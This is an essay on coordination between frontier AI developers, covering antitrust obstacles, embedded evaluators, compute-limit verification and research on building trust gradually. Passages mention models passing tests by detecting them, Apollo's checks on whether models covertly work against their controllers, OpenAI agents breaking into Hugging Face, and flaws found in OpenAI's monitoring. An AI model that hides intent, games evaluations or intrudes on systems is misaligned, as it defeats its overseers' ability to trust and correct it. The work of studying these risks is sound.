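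Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover rivals that design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. They would be safer with a contract for the project, because the rule-of-reason protection applies to making or carrying out a contract. The Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so it probably wouldn't protect a pacing agreement. The Act also protects organisations that write standards through an open and balanced process, but not the companies taking part.

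A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before it starts a project. The department can reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Even after a favourable letter, the department can change its mind, and state attorneys general and customers can still sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. The process can be quick when officials want it to be. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer requests about public-health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

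The agencies addressed attack reports in their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. They explained that companies were unlikely to get into antitrust trouble for properly designed exchanges of technical details about threats, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, passed the following year, went further and created an antitrust exemption for such exchanges. Congress originally set the Act to expire in September 2025, so a company should check that it is still in force before relying on it. Neither the statement nor the Act was written for reports of a model that deceives its users or helps somebody make a weapon.

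| Arrangement | 2014 statement | Cooperative research Act | Business review letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack reports | Covers technical cyber threats | Possibly, under a contract | Useful for threats outside cybersecurity |
| Cross-evaluation | No | Probably, under a contract | Useful, especially for unreleased models |
| Common test standards | No | Protects a qualifying standards body, but not its members | Useful |
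| Agreed release conditions | No | Doubtful | Essential before signing |
| Pacing agreement | No | Probably excluded | The department might decline to answer or threaten to sue |

Companies also used to have more general guidance, in guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the agencies published in 2000. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, these included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies were unlikely to challenge. One zone covered collaborations whose participants had no more than 20% of any affected market, and another covered research projects that faced at least three independent competitors. The leading AI developers would probably have been too large for the first zone and too few for the second, but they could still have used the guidelines to predict how officials would assess a project.

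The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that court decisions and new technology had made them outdated. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* notes that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, dissented. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December. The Justice Department issued AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes, not guidance on cooperation between rivals.

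### The exemption dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September, Amodei called on developers to slow down together and asked the government to help or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman agreed that common safety requirements were needed but didn't think OpenAI had to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

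Mondaq reported that Ferguson said on 15 September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business, a moat is anything that keeps new competitors out. Sacks has a similar worry about strict rules. An exemption would also let the large developers help shape the industry's pace.

His predecessor, Lina Khan, had said the day before that AI companies had no exemption from existing laws, and that those laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thought companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that they needed no exemption for legitimate safety work, "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

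The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, the official then in charge of its antitrust division, referred to the 2014 cybersecurity statement when discussing safety cooperation, and said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". A meeting is useful, but it does not protect a laboratory from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of the scheme would not have given the companies immunity. Woodward also may not have the final say, since President Trump had in July nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division.

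On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, making paid subscriptions less valuable. They relied heavily on the chief executives' public statements of 12 September, and also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories called for government support in slowing automated AI development. According to Huamani's Associated Press report, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

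The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because executives can support the same idea in public without promising each other anything. They also have to show that they were harmed. Another federal judge in California, Rita Lin, recently dismissed a claim that Google's search agreements had stifled innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers may have similar trouble proving which model they would have had without the alleged slowdown. But even a weak case costs money to defend against, and the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal messages if it survives long enough.

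By October the industry's request seemed to have grown well beyond a waiver for some conversations. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. On the same day, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

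The Chamber's panel published its views on 17 November. Most contributors opposed a formal exemption, but the most common view was that official guidance would help. One expert wanted "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters, but warned that industries had a long history of using safety to justify standards that hurt competition. Another thought the answer was regulation before release, because the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber chose the panel and didn't say how many people held each view, so these views are informed opinion rather than a survey of antitrust experts.

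### Felstead's proposed reforms

In 2025, before the dispute began, Felstead suggested several ways to make the law clearer. He wanted Congress to amend the cooperative research Act so that developers could agree to pause in response to a specific danger, through a process that had to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. He also supported an exemption, based on the cybersecurity Act, for sharing information about serious risks from frontier models. The Law Reform Institute had already drafted such an exemption, with a separate power for the Justice Department and the FTC to seek court orders against anticompetitive conduct.

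Felstead expected gridlock in Congress, so he also proposed steps the agencies could take themselves. They could publish new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research, issue a policy statement like the one on cybersecurity, or encourage developers to request a business review.

The information-sharing exemption is the best of his proposals for Congress, because it would protect useful work from private lawsuits without letting companies agree on what to sell. An exemption for pauses is harder to write well. If the companies decide what counts as a danger, they can pause whenever a rival is catching up. If a public body decides, it might as well order the pause itself, which would avoid the antitrust problem and cover developers that hadn't joined the agreement.

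### Does the law block safety work?

The law is a real obstacle to a pacing agreement. The 1978 ruling makes such an agreement hard to defend on safety grounds, the cooperative research Act probably doesn't cover it, and the agencies can't stop customers from suing. Felstead quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allowed, so the companies did not invent the problem in September 2026. The lawsuit shows that even public support for a slowdown can bring legal costs.

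For the other kinds of safety work, antitrust is often a poor excuse for not cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and no antitrust case seems to have followed. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share information about threats. Felstead wants the law changed, but even he thinks most forms of cooperation he discusses would probably survive a legal challenge. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Officials who served under Biden and Trump (Khan, Kanter, Ferguson and Woodward) all doubted that AI companies needed special treatment.

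Legal uncertainty can still delay a legitimate project. A cautious lawyer may think that sharing an incident report has little benefit for the company and carries a small risk of an expensive lawsuit. That risk is a reason to keep the report technical and get legal advice, which might take a few weeks, but it doesn't justify months of silence about a flaw that affects other developers.

If a company cites antitrust law as its reason for not cooperating, a rival can ask which part of the project worries the company's lawyers and offer to remove it. If the company still objects, the two can jointly ask the government for a business review letter. Refusing to request one wouldn't prove bad faith, because an unclear answer could leave both companies worse off. But a company that also won't name the problem or accept a narrower project is probably using the law as an excuse.

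## Checking that partners do what they promised

Once lawyers have approved a joint project, each partner still has to check that the other is doing its part, which is hard because the evidence usually contains trade secrets. Suppose a rival has promised three months of safety tests before every major release. Its test records would show whether it kept the promise, but also what its next model can do and roughly when it will go on sale. The partners therefore need someone who can read the records and reveal very little of what they contain.

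Evaluators, like developers, have information to protect, such as their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect both sides' privacy, and notes that security worries make many developers hesitate to give evaluators deep access.

Developers can check a partner's promises through published reports, tests by outsiders, assessors inside the partner company, or monitoring of its computers. Each method is more intrusive than the one before.

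### Reading what a company publishes

A published safety report contains only what the company chose to include. The company will be embarrassed if a claim in it turns out to be false, but a rival can't tell from the report whether the claim is true.

A reviewer who sees the evidence behind a report can check it more thoroughly. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft of a critical review by its own staff. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

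These reviews can contradict the company. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism does not show that the risk was high, but a rival that had read only Anthropic's report could have mistaken a weak argument for a sound one.

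### Testing from outside

An outside test shows how a model behaves without relying on its developer's claims. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered deception, hacking ability and the planning of laboratory work. The developer reveals little secret information, since testers mostly learn what customers can find out after launch.

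Testers rarely get much time, though. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen, gives two weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and eight days for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), some evaluators could also publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their text.

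Most of these tests are also "black-box", meaning the tester sees only the model's answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares this to doing biology without a microscope. A model may pass by noticing the test and behaving well in response.

The bigger gap for a suspicious rival is that the test covers only the version the developer handed over. It can't show whether the developer waited for the results, released the same version, or is running something more dangerous internally, as OpenAI was before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

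### Assessors inside the company

Most promises between rivals concern a company's conduct, and an embedded evaluator is much more useful for checking these than an outside tester. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to employees. They can then verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, but they also see far more secrets than any outside tester does.

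The first arrangements date from autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors a month later, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out the terms of one of these agreements. The comparison below adds details from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

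| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's September pledge | Four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Code, training data and saved models, for agreed questions, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
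| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees, though Apollo can suggest some |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports with independent conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance, and METR can object in public | Confidential material, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable |

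Apollo will test four claims by OpenAI about whether its models covertly work against the people controlling them: that training doesn't reward this, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't tried it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. Apollo considers its right to describe such limits essential to the deal, and a rival should too, because a report is much more useful when readers can see what evidence is missing.

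The other arrangements are narrower. Anthropic has three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, but the partnership is at an early stage.

METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. In November, METR and OpenAI were still negotiating the scope of a second assessment, which would cover the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It can't publish results about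 models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce expects to spend about eight more weeks at OpenAI in early 2027, partly studying how test results affect decisions to release a model. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, although they are brief and exclude the company's internal Slack messages, and so fall short of the access Altman promised in September. He also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for a partner. If OpenAI promised Anthropic three months of tests before each release, nobody would be responsible under these agreements for checking that it tested for that long.

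### What assessors have found so far

The published findings come mostly from shorter engagements. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test its internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that could not disclose where OpenAI had redacted it. A partner in any similar agreement should ask for a retest, so that it doesn't have to rely on the company's own account of its repairs.

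In March, a METR researcher had spent three weeks on the same kind of exercise at Anthropic and also found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of reviews. So at both companies, an outsider found flaws that their own staff had missed.

METR's report of 5 November found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This is a good reason to redact them, but a rival that wants to confirm the finding has little to rely on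 except METR's reputation.

### Who chooses the assessor, and who can dismiss it

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. Reuters reported that both developers had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

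METR takes no money from developers for its evaluations, though it acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models. It has raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees. Anthropic is paying its evaluator, Accenture, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, so Accenture will have a good deal to lose if it offends Anthropic, its first client.

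*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the harshest criticism. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks can't remove those examiners.

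Gyges wrote before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. METR has also publicly embarrassed Anthropic twice, in May and November, without losing its access. That is decent evidence of METR's independent judgement, but it can't show what Anthropic would do about a finding that threatened a product launch.

Employees may be afraid to talk to assessors in any case. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that when he asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over access after Altman's promise, "nobody had a good answer." Private interviews, which METR has proposed, would help more than a longer list of approved employees.

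Rivals could fix some of these problems in their own agreement. Each could nominate five assessors and let the other pick one. Each could pay two years' fees in advance to a third party, so that the assessor wouldn't lose income over an unwelcome finding. The agreement could also require any company that cut off an assessor's access to tell its partner within a week, whatever the reason.

State law can also stop developers from cancelling audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers, whereas the White House accord's auditor requirement is voluntary. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. But an auditor working for a state will check only what the statute requires, so rivals that have promised each other more will still need their own assessor.

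### One assessor inside several rivals

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also put four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, through the same process for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four gave METR non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had before. An assessor like this could tell each company whether the others had kept a promise, without revealing any company's records to the others.

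The present confidentiality rules mostly prevent that. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what METR's team at Anthropic sees. There are good reasons for these restrictions. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and can't forget useful ideas they have learned. An assessor that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

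Companies can still check each other's promises across an information barrier if the findings they share are short enough. Anthropic and OpenAI could agree on the exact wording of a promise and the evidence that would confirm it. A separate METR team in each company would then answer "kept", "broken" or "unable to tell", and METR would publish both answers on the same day.

The contracts would have to let METR give its answer without the host's approval and disclose if the host had refused it evidence. They would also have to bar METR from sharing anything else, such as a model's scores, the size of a training run or a launch date. This would protect trade secrets and keep each company from learning how close the other is to AGI. It would also be safer under competition law than having an auditor tell every developer when to stop.

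An assessor that works with several developers depends less on any one of them, but a mistake in its methods would mislead all of them at once, so they should occasionally have a second organisation repeat the work.

### Monitoring computing use

Promises about the scale of training need another kind of evidence. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count those chips and measure what they do.

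The most detailed recent plan is for governments. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard AI chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

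To find chips, states would combine supply-chain records, power consumption data, whistleblower reports, inspections and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring to build into them. Scher and colleagues concede that this risks leaking sensitive information. A rival that saw the records would learn how much computing power a developer has and how the developer divides it between research and customers.

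### A worked example: a limit on training

Suppose two developers promise not to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train any one model during the next 180 days. That is a thousand times the limit that Scher and colleagues want. In units of 10²⁴ FLOP, which are easier to work with, the developers' limit is 1,000.

One of the developers has 100,000 chips, and each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they can do 8.64 units a day, or about 1,555 units in 180 days. The company gives its embedded evaluator this account:

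| Declared use | Units |
|---|---|
| Training the new model | 900 |
| Serving customers | 500 |
| Small experiments | 100 |
| Idle or under repair | 55 |

The last two lines add up to only 155 units, too few to hide a second large training run. But the declared run, at 900 units, is just 100 below the limit. The company would have broken its promise if the "small experiments" and most of the supposedly idle time had gone into the same model. It would also have broken it if the chips had worked 15% more efficiently during training than it claimed, because the run would then have been 1,035 units, not 900.

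The evaluator therefore needs a list of the chips the company owns and rents, purchase contracts and electricity bills to check the list against, and records of which job ran on which chips. It should measure the chips' efficiency itself and rerun a few randomly chosen short stretches of the training run from saved versions of the model, to see whether the records match what happened. The evaluator would tell the rival only whether the company had stayed within the limit, based on the chips the evaluator knew about.

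The most obvious way to cheat falls under that last qualification. If the company had rented another 50,000 chips abroad through a firm with a different name, the evaluator might never hear of them. A non-profit with six staff doesn't have the means that intelligence agencies have of finding a data centre.

Some training also looks like serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the good ones, and producing them uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does. If a little over a fifth of the apparent customer work were really training, the company would be over the limit. The evaluator could compare the total with customers' bills, but Anthropic keeps customer data off limits.

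A company could also distil a rival's model and skip some of the training. Or it might find a better algorithm and produce a much stronger model without exceeding the limit. That wouldn't be cheating unless the agreement covered it, but it would defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues expect this problem and want to restrict research on algorithms as well as the scale of training.

A clean report should reassure a rival more when the evaluator catches more violations. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the company has kept its promise, and the evaluator catches 70% of violations and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 83%. In the earlier example, a company needed to be 97% sure of its rival before agreeing to a three-month pause. If past conduct is a good guide to the next three months, the evaluator would have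 to catch about 95% of violations to justify that much confidence.

More frequent reports would make this easier. If the company could resume training after one bad month, it would risk losing $100 million instead of $300 million, and would need to be only 91% sure. An evaluator that caught 85% of violations would then be good enough. The partners could estimate the share it actually catches by having each company add a few false entries to its records, with the other's consent, and counting how many the evaluator finds.

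## Moving from small exchanges to joint development

After a rival delivers what it promised in a first project and an assessor confirms it, someone may propose something bigger, such as a shared research team or a joint pause. The company then has to decide how much it can infer from a good record on a $1 million exchange about a rival whose cheating could cost it $300 million. Economists have studied this problem in theory and in experiments with volunteers playing for small sums, and in 1987 a group of American chip companies faced it with real secrets at stake.

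### Why starting small can work

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled two partners who are unsure about each other. They jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. A good partner gains more from lasting cooperation than from a single betrayal, while a bad one will eventually betray whatever happens. If the stakes start low, a bad partner may reveal itself before it can do much damage, and good partners can reach lasting cooperation however pessimistic they were at first.

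In Watson's 2002 follow-up, *Starting Small and Commitment*, the most efficient arrangements also start with small stakes that grow, and good and bad partners separate quickly. This differs from the 1999 result, which assumed the partners could renegotiate along the way.

The stakes mustn't rise too fast, though, because a bad partner that expects a much bigger project soon would rather behave well until then (Hua and Watson, 2022, *Starting small in project choice*).

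For example, a company might think there is a 60% chance that its partner is reliable. In each round, the company gains the stake if the partner cooperates. If the partner cheats, the company loses three times the stake and the relationship ends.

| Plan | If the partner is reliable (60%) | If the partner is a cheat (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds at 100, cheats act at once | 200 | −300 | 0 |
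| A round at 10, then one at 100, cheats act at once | 110 | −30 | 54 |
| A round at 10, then one at 100, cheats wait | 110 | 10 − 300 = −290 | −50 |

The small first round is worth 54 if it exposes the cheats. If they wait for the large stake before cheating, the same plan loses 50, and the company would have done better to risk 100 from the start.

After a first round without cheating, the company still can't tell whether its partner is reliable or is waiting to cheat later. If every cheat would have acted in the first round, the partner must be reliable. If every cheat would have waited, the chance that the partner is reliable is still 60%, and a second round at 100 has an expected value of 60 − 120 = −60, so the company should stop after the first. If half would have waited, the chance rises to 75%, and the second round's expected value is zero.

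A small first round can give a cheat a reason to wait. Suppose cooperating earns the stake, cheating earns three times the stake, and the cheat values money in the next round at half as much as money now. If both stakes are 100, cheating now is worth 300, while cooperating now and cheating in the next round is worth 100 + 150 = 250, so it cheats now. If the first stake is 10 and the second is 100, cheating now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 10 + 150 = 160, so it cooperates in the first round.

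To make this cheat act early, the company can raise the stake by at most about a third each round, so going from 10 to 100 takes nine rounds. The company would gain about 370 from a reliable partner over those nine rounds, but lose 30 to a cheat in the first. Starting would be worthwhile even if the partner had only a 10% chance of being reliable, since 10% of 370 is more than 90% of 30. This is a simple example of Watson's result, but it relies on the company having time for nine rounds.

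A partner's good conduct when the stakes are low is weak evidence of how it will act when they are high, and it is weakest when the partner knows that a big project comes next. So a company shouldn't promise the big project in advance as a reward for doing the small one.

### Tests with real players

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested this on 110 students at the University of Wisconsin. Each student played 20 two-round games, each with a new partner. In every round, a player could either take some points or give the other player three times as many. A player always earned more by taking, but both earned more if both gave than if both took. The researchers varied how much of a fixed total stake fell in the second round.

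| Share of the stakes in round two | Cooperated in round one | Cooperated in round two | Average joint earnings (minimum 20, maximum 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Starting with a smaller stake helped, but only when the increase was moderate. Andreoni and Samuelson estimated that pairs earned most when the second stake was one and a half to two times the first. When it was nine times the first, almost everyone cooperated in the first round but almost nobody did in the second.

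The best split also earned only about 5% more than equal stakes, still far below the maximum of 60. In games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in the first round 232 times, but both cooperated again in only 26 of those games. This result is a reason for companies not to treat one successful exchange as proof of good faith.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues got a much more encouraging result in *One Step at a Time* (2020). They put 256 people, mostly students in Beijing, into groups of four. In each of twelve periods, every member had 20 points and could give either a set amount or nothing. If all four gave, each got back double that amount. If anyone gave nothing, the others lost what they had given.

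Some groups faced a high stake of 14 points throughout (slightly lower in two early sessions). Others played six periods at 2 points and then switched to the high stake. In the gradual groups, the stake rose by 2 points each period until it reached the high stake in the seventh. By the last period, 11 of the 18 gradual groups were still cooperating, compared with 6 of the 18 that had switched and 3 of the 18 that had started high.

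The sudden jump in the stake caused most of the loss of cooperation. Before it, about 70% of the groups playing for 2 points were succeeding, about the same as the gradual groups. In the period when the stake jumped, success fell to 33%, although the share of individuals who gave fell by only about 15 percentage points, because one nervous member was enough to make a group of four fail. With so few groups, the comparison is not conclusive. Averaged over all six high-stake periods, the advantage of a gradual rise over a jump narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

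The two experiments had different results mainly because they used different games. The one in Beijing was a stag hunt, so players held back only for fear that someone else would, and a series of small successes reduced that fear. The one in Wisconsin was a prisoner's dilemma, and practice didn't make taking any less profitable. If a rival faces a prisoner's dilemma, a gradual approach may only postpone the cheating.

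Ye and colleagues also reshuffled everyone into new groups for a second stage. People from gradual groups were more likely to give at first (86% versus 74% for everyone else), but the difference disappeared after one period. They had learned to expect cooperation from strangers, and their experience in the new groups soon changed that expectation. Likewise, a company that has worked well with Anthropic can't assume that Meta will be as cooperative, or that a rival's new safety team will behave like the old one.

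Other experiments give gradualism mixed support. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues, 2008) compared investments that could only grow with one-off investments and two other arrangements, and reported mixed results. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) found that gradualism sometimes lowered the partners' joint earnings compared with a simple choice between full trust and none. A partner that would have been reliable from the start loses money while it proves itself. Still, people seem to discover gradualism for themselves. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), players could choose how to divide the stakes between two rounds and, according to Hua and Watson, used small starts to achieve cooperation.

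Students playing for a few dollars are a poor stand-in for AI companies, so the experiments are most useful as warnings about mistakes that people make even when the rules are simple. The most relevant mistake is jumping from a small stake to a large one, because several proposals for AI include such a jump.

### What happened at SEMATECH

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in the world market for memory chips, and the US government worried that its weapons would depend on foreign parts. In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed a consortium called SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. Congress provided about $100 million a year through the Defense Department, and the members roughly matched it. Each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also sent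 engineers to work at SEMATECH's plant in Austin, Texas, for months or years at a time.

This was joint development, with shared staff, money and equipment. The original plan was for members to develop better production methods together and take them back to their own companies. IBM and AT&T each contributed a process for making a memory chip so that staff at the plant could practise on it.

But a chipmaker's production process was also one of its main advantages over the other members. Good manufacturers had the most to teach and the least to learn, and members were reluctant to share their best methods. They also made different kinds of chips and struggled to agree on what to study.

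SEMATECH therefore turned to its members' suppliers. It paid equipment makers to improve their machines, tested the results and helped set common specifications. All the members needed better machines, and none had to reveal how it used them. Not everyone liked the new approach. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris followed in 1993. T. J. Rodgers, who ran a smaller chipmaker outside the consortium, complained that public money was helping its big members at their competitors' expense.

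American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales in the early 1990s. SEMATECH may have helped, but Intel's success with processors, a trade agreement with Japan and new Korean competition for Japan's memory-chip makers also contributed. In 1994 the consortium decided to stop asking for federal money after 1996, and it continued without that funding.

In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members' research spending with that of other American chip companies before and after the consortium began. They estimated that SEMATECH led members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly 9%.

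Irwin and Klenow explained why lower research spending might not mean that the consortium had failed. Spending should have risen if the consortium existed to make companies pay for research that they would otherwise have left to others. If it let companies share work that each had been duplicating, they could have got the same results for less, and spending should have fallen. The estimate fits the second explanation better. It also suggests that the members had a good reason to pay for SEMATECH themselves, so the subsidy may not have bought much additional research. The estimate doesn't measure how much useful knowledge the consortium produced, and companies that chose to join may have differed from the rest in other ways.

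Frontier developers would probably run into the same reluctance. Training methods matter to an AI company as production processes did to a chipmaker, and the leader has the least to learn from sharing them. The supplier projects are a better model. AI developers depend on many of the same chips, cloud services and testing contractors. Rivals could jointly pay for a test environment that agents can't escape from, and let each member try to break it. All of them would benefit, and none would have to explain how it trains its models.

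The fall in research spending is less welcome when the subject is safety. Duplicated work on a chip-making tool wastes money, but duplicated safety research can be useful because two teams looking for the same flaw may find different ones, as the 2025 cross-evaluation suggested. Partners in a joint safety project should therefore promise not to cut their own safety budgets because of the project.

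### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The most dramatic promise of joint work is in OpenAI's charter of April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" is close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and assist it instead. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

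The promise has a sound purpose. In the two-team race model, the leader cuts its precautions because a follower is close behind. If the follower drops out, the leader can be as careful as it likes, and it would also gain the follower's engineers and computing power for safety work.

OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. It might never have to, because it decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, cares enough about safety and has a better-than-even chance of success. Two honest people could easily disagree about that chance by 30 percentage points, and a company with a lot to lose will tend to prefer the lower figure. OpenAI also needs to know whether a rival is safety-conscious before assisting it under the clause, and by Altman's account it can't tell whether Anthropic is.

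The timing is also bad. The clause requires nothing of OpenAI for years, then suddenly requires it to give up the race when winning seems most valuable. The groups in Beijing had trouble with a sevenfold increase in the stakes, and the increase here would be far larger. OpenAI's main competitors also don't seem to have made a similar promise.

OpenAI and Anthropic once came close to merging, for a different reason. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI's board, which had just dismissed Altman, had approached Amodei about replacing him and merging the two companies. Amodei declined, and Altman was back within days. The episode is weak evidence about the charter, but it shows how hard it would be to merge rivals in a crisis.

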